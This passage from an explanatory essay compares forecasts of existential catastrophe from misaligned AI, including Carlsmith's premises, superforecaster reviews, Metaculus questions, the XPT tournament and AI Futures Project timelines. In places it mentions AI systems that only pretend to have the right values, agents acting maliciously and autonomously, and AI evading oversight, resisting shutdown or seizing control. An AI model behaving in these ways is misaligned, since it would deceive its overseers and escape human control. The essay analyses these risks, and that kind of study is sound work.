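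The comparison is imperfect because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a powerful AI might search for whatever outcome scores highest by its learned values. Such a search can find strange cases in which a small error in those values matters a great deal. Grace also acknowledged that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the right values, and whose real values could be almost anything.

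Her other main objection was to the assumption that greater intelligence brings control. A genius in the Stone Age had far less power than an average person has today, because most human power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, so an AI somewhat cleverer than one person should not be able to match it alone. People also rarely find that taking over the world is the best way to get what they want. It might be easier for an AI, but it would have to be far easier to be worth attempting. These points count against the fifth premise, though less if millions of AI systems work together.

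Finally, she rewrote the whole argument with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual can, but few people expect them to end civilisation. If the difference is that corporations are made up of people, or are not clever enough, then the argument about AI should include that as an explicit premise.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argued point by point that earlier work had already dealt with some of Grace's objections and that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids the rest. Grace concluded that AI was a reasonable concern but couldn't see why anyone would think catastrophe "overwhelmingly likely". Beckstead did not think so either. He put the chance of such a catastrophe at 15% given AGI by 2070, so her argument fits his estimate about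 as well as a lower one.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Another entry, Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, kept Carlsmith's structure but treated the probabilities as uncertain. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. The questions were rewritten to match the fund's, so they were conditional on AGI having arrived and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Bates picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

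Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Low results are common because a single very low answer makes the product small, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. Bates chose 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, as the headline estimate. Multiplying the survey's estimates without accounting for this uncertainty had given 18.7%.

For betting odds, however, the ordinary average is the right one. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 29%. A ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is then worth $15 to you, the average of $1 and $29. If you used the geometric mean of the odds, you would value it at only $6. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an employee of the FTX Foundation asked what could justify using the geometric mean to form a probability. Another commenter defended it as a good default,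 with exceptions, for combining forecasts from people of similar expertise. The ordinary average of the 5,000 results was close to Beckstead's 15%, so the analysis gives him little reason to change his estimate.

Drawing each answer from a different person also removes any correlation between the answers for different steps. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think a misaligned system would be hard to stop, and random draws separate those two views. However, the survey respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk were roughly the same as the products of their answers for the separate steps, which is one piece of evidence against Soares's objection.

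### The superforecasters' review

The Future Fund had also begun a project in which superforecasters would review Carlsmith's report. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and updated their forecasts a final time in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The last row of this table divides each total by the probability of the first premise.

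| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Lifland | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficult | 40% | 90% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 80% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
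| All six | 5% | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| All six, given the first | 8% | 81% | 46% | about 1% |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. Their probabilities for these premises multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. For the last three premises, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%, a fiftyfold difference. They were more worried than Carlsmith about how hard alignment would be, but far more confident that people would contain alignment failures.

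Multiplying their six probabilities gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the total. Soares had warned about this pattern, but it may have another cause. Each figure is the median of many forecasts, and the product of medians doesn't necessarily equal the median of the products.

On a question very close to the fund's own, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of catastrophe through loss of control by 2200. Adopting that 6% would have taken Beckstead past the lower prize threshold. Their answers also give a rough idea of how much Carlsmith's 2070 deadline matters. If their 1% chance of catastrophe by 2070 came entirely from scenarios with AGI, the chance by that date, given AGI, would be 2.5%. Extending the deadline to 2200 therefore more than doubles the risk. The same adjustment would raise Carlsmith's converted 8% to about 19%, above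 Beckstead's 15%.

Soares and Carlsmith had also argued about what people would do after a serious failure. Soares expected them to waste the warning, as he thought they were doing with the coronavirus pandemic, which had not led to a ban on the riskiest virus research. He also thought it unlikely that an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres.

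The superforecasters' low estimates made Carlsmith only somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, and he gave no new overall probability. Their written arguments hadn't moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people saw less risk than he did. He also regarded the sixth premise as largely a question of philosophy.

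By 2026, AI agents had provided some direct evidence on the third and fourth premises. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described recent cases in which agents acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways people did not understand. If an agent behaves well in testing but acts this way in use, its training has failed to carry over to new situations, which makes the third premise more likely. No such case has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control unless they became much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Carlsmith expected early warnings like these incidents, and they could make the fourth premise less likely if developers and governments act on them.

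## Metaculus and other forecasters, in 2022 and in 2026

Beckstead did not cite Metaculus, a public forecasting website, as a basis for any of his probabilities. Other people compared the site's forecasts with the Future Fund's. Hadshar, for example, listed Metaculus forecasts of AI catastrophe beside the 5.8% she had worked out for the Future Fund.

Anyone can join Metaculus and forecast, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explained. For a yes-or-no question, users enter a probability, and for a date, they spread their probability over the possible years. The site combines these into a "community prediction", which gives more weight to recent forecasts, and awards points for accuracy when a question resolves. In the results discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the professional forecasters who work with Metaculus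 did much better than the community prediction.

### The weak and strong AGI questions

Metaculus has two main questions about when AGI will arrive. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) uses the lower standard, usually called weak AGI, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) uses a higher one, strong AGI. Each standard requires a single system to pass four tests.

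| Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person | Pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose it |
| Score 90% on a test of common sense that turns on ambiguous pronouns | Control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from the instructions |
| Beat three quarters of students in the SAT mathematics exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Average 90% on exam questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each |
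| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |

In the strong version, the judges can send images and audio as well as text. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces this version.

According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median date on 31 October 2022, five weeks after the fund's announcement, was 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. A median of 2040 means a better than even chance by 2043, whereas Beckstead gave 20%. But the fund counted AI as AGI only if it would transform the world about as much as cheap AI that could do any job. A system could pass all eight tests in a laboratory, at enormous cost, without anyone employing it. Conversely, Beckstead would probably have counted an AI that automated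 scientific research even if it couldn't build a model car.

Metaculus users don't expect AGI to replace all workers quickly. In 2026, the few who answered a question about employment expected about 40% of American adults to still have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% now. On another Metaculus question, they expected the world economy to be growing by about 7% a year at that point, which is very fast by today's standards but much slower than full automation might allow. The 2040 median is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that 20% was too low.

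### Metaculus on catastrophe

Hadshar reported a 3.99% chance on Metaculus that an AI failure would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that one would kill more than 95%. These figures come from a chain of questions about whether a global catastrophe will happen, whether AI will have caused it and how many people it will kill. Together they imply a 48% chance that a catastrophe caused by AI would kill nearly everyone. By June 2026 the Metaculus forecast of this was 30%.

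Neither figure is directly comparable with Beckstead's 15%. His estimate is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, while these figures include the possibility that it never arrives. They also cover only the period to 2100, whereas he set no deadline for the catastrophe. The definitions differ too, because the Metaculus one is based on deaths. If AI took control and left everyone alive but powerless, that would be a catastrophe under the fund's definition but not under Metaculus's. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity, followed by a full recovery, would count towards the 3.99% but not towards the 15%.

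The first difference is too small to explain the gap. Metaculus users' dates suggest that they gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070. If so, the chance that AI kills 95% of people by 2100, given AGI by 2070, is at most 1.9% divided by 50%, or 3.8%. The limit for the milder catastrophe is 8%. The rest of the gap must come from catastrophes after 2100, catastrophes that leave most people alive, or a real disagreement about the danger.

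In 2026, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI arrives. Someone who expected humanity to lose control slowly could accept both this estimate and Beckstead's 15%, because the Metaculus question covers only five years.

### Samotsvety, and Lifland's case against Metaculus

Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, estimated a much higher risk. In 2022 it gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. In January 2023 it gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Interpolating linearly between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 52% by 2043. Dividing the 25% by the 81% gives roughly a 31% risk of takeover if AGI arrives this century, though the team defined advanced AI differently in the two forecasts. That risk is about twice Beckstead's figure.

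In its timelines, Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass for a top-5% human with access to experts when questioned by judges trying to expose it. This definition is based on ability rather than effects on jobs. One argument for such a test, made in the discussion of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, was that economic effects will probably lag behind the most advanced systems, which may be the most dangerous. The fund had partly allowed for this lag by counting any AI that caused extinction as AGI.

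When readers asked why the 25% was about ten times the Metaculus figure, Eli Lifland, a member of the team, said he gave Metaculus little weight on AI. This was mainly because the site rewards shallow forecasts on a huge number of questions. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of those forecasting AI there had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He also said that anyone could open an account, so the crowd was not selected for good records. Some readers added that a person who wrongly dismisses extinction will never lose points for it.

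The Anthony question itself offers some support for the first complaint. In October 2025, one of the "key factors" that users had voted for was that an AI would become a student at an art school in Vienna. But choosing better forecasters doesn't necessarily produce a higher estimate. In 2022, a much larger group with proven records was forecasting the same risks, and its estimates were lower than those on Metaculus.

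### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other risks. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their views with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for both accuracy and good written arguments.

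Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. High scorers tended to see less risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a 0.088% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. This would be a reason to trust the lower numbers if people who are good at predicting others' opinions were also good at predicting the distant future. Hadshar suggested that superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another, being a small social group who talk about forecasting a lot.

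A survey after the tournament offers the closest comparison with the fund's estimates, because it defined AGI almost as the fund did. Beckstead's 2070 figure in the table comes from the trapezoid described earlier.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Beckstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | about 41% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | no estimate |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | no estimate |
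| Any misalignment catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | not asked | not asked | 15% |

The survey covered only extinction. One of the main arguments against high estimates was that millions of people live in remote places and AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. That is a good reason to doubt extinction, but it hardly affects the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future, so an AI expert who gave 6% for extinction could easily have agreed with Beckstead's 15%.

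The question also didn't require AI to be the cause of the extinction. In the tournament, superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%. If they took the survey question literally, their answer of 1% implies that AGI would hardly raise that risk. More likely, they read it as a question about AI, in which case the 1% is more than four times the 0.225% that the same people had given when they didn't suppose AGI.

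Respondents to this survey earned nothing for accuracy, and only 23 AI experts answered. Some answers were also inconsistent. The AI experts gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 5% chance by 2100. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

The wording of the questions also affected the forecast dates. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by 2050 that AGI existed, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. A straight line between these gives about 42% for 2070, three times their direct answer and almost the same as Beckstead's. Hadshar reported that they also gave a median of 2060 for an AI that passed a set of tests easier than those for strong AGI, which Metaculus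 then expected in 2040. In May 2023, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may explain part of the change, since the tournament had ended by then and the survey of Carlsmith's reviewers was only just starting.

The tournament's short-run forecasts for AI were much too cautious. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the superforecasters by more. These errors are a strong reason to distrust the 13% for AGI by 2070. They are less reason to distrust the 1% and the 6%, which assume that AGI has arrived, because a forecaster who misjudged how fast AI improves could still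 be right about whether people will keep control of it.

### Where the dates stand in late 2026

Since 2022, the median Metaculus forecast date for strong AGI has moved about a decade earlier, while the median for weak AGI has ended up close to its 2022 date.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
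| A few months later | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between 2022 and 2026, The Decoder reported that Metaculus's median forecast for weakly general AI had moved to January 2026, from October 2042 about a year earlier. January 2026 passed and the question stayed open. The reason may be the question's resolution criteria more than the limits of AI. The criteria require that a system has seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which is hard to show for a model trained on much of the internet.

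The forecasts are also not fully consistent with each other. In the second half of 2026, the median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence on Metaculus was 28 months. Adding that to the weak AGI date of September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date for strong AGI on the same page. Different people answer each question and medians don't have to add up, but a difference of a year or two between such dates means little.

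The AI Futures Project, where Lifland now works with Daniel Kokotajlo, gives earlier dates for a harder target. Its forecasters use several milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather keep its AI researchers and no humans than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
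- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The third is closest to the fund's AGI, although it leaves out physical work. Kokotajlo's median for it was 2028 when the group published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. By January 2026 his median was December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved it about a year and a half earlier because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than expected. Kokotajlo then expected an Automated Coder in mid-2028, and Lifland expected one in mid-2030.

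The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. They estimated that AI itself had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

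Lifland and colleagues checked the date in several ways. If progress continued at its recent rate, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Extending the speedup that researchers report from using AI gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. But these methods share much of their evidence, most of it about a single company, and METR considered any speedup from 1.3-fold to threefold plausible. The team also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Their explanation of why the earlier model had failed was still preliminary, so the same model could be wrong again in either direction.

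Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which the AI Futures Project had made explicit in August. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, which would make that assumption false. Beckstead's 20% already included the possibility of a deliberate slowdown.

### How close AI is to the fund's bar

AI is now closest to replacing people in software and AI research. The AI Futures Project cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas were promising, at least on tasks with checkable answers. If AI could take over research entirely, that might meet the fund's definition of AGI even if people kept most other jobs.

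AI companies still need their human staff, though. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI made their software engineers about twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times. The November findings suggest that the gap is closing faster than he thought, but a Superhuman AI Researcher does not exist yet. Even building one would show only that AI can do AI research, whereas the fund asked about every kind of job.

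Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from mid-2026, argued that AI was in a sense already clever enough for most knowledge work. AI still fell short because it got confused, made things up, often misunderstood its situation and was bad at pursuing a task on its own. The post gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2034, and a 25% chance by 2027.

The fund's definition also depended on what AI actually did to the world, not just on which jobs it was able to do. Astral Codex Ten expected a delay between the two, with an even chance that AI would take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to doing half of them. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most workplaces once they had become invaluable. AI could do much of the work of installing itself and training the staff, though regulation could slow adoption. In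 the post's most likely scenario, AI reaches the required ability in 2031 and automates more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, a few years before the fund's 2043 date.

The same post gave a 20% chance that the first AI systems powerful enough to eliminate humanity would want to do so. That is close to Beckstead's 15%, but it is conditional on more powerful AI. The post also gave a 30% chance that, if humanity survived, its future would be permanently curtailed in some other way, such as by a dictator who controlled the AI or by nuclear war. Together, the two risks come to 44%, but the fund's definition covered only loss of control, which excludes much of the second risk.
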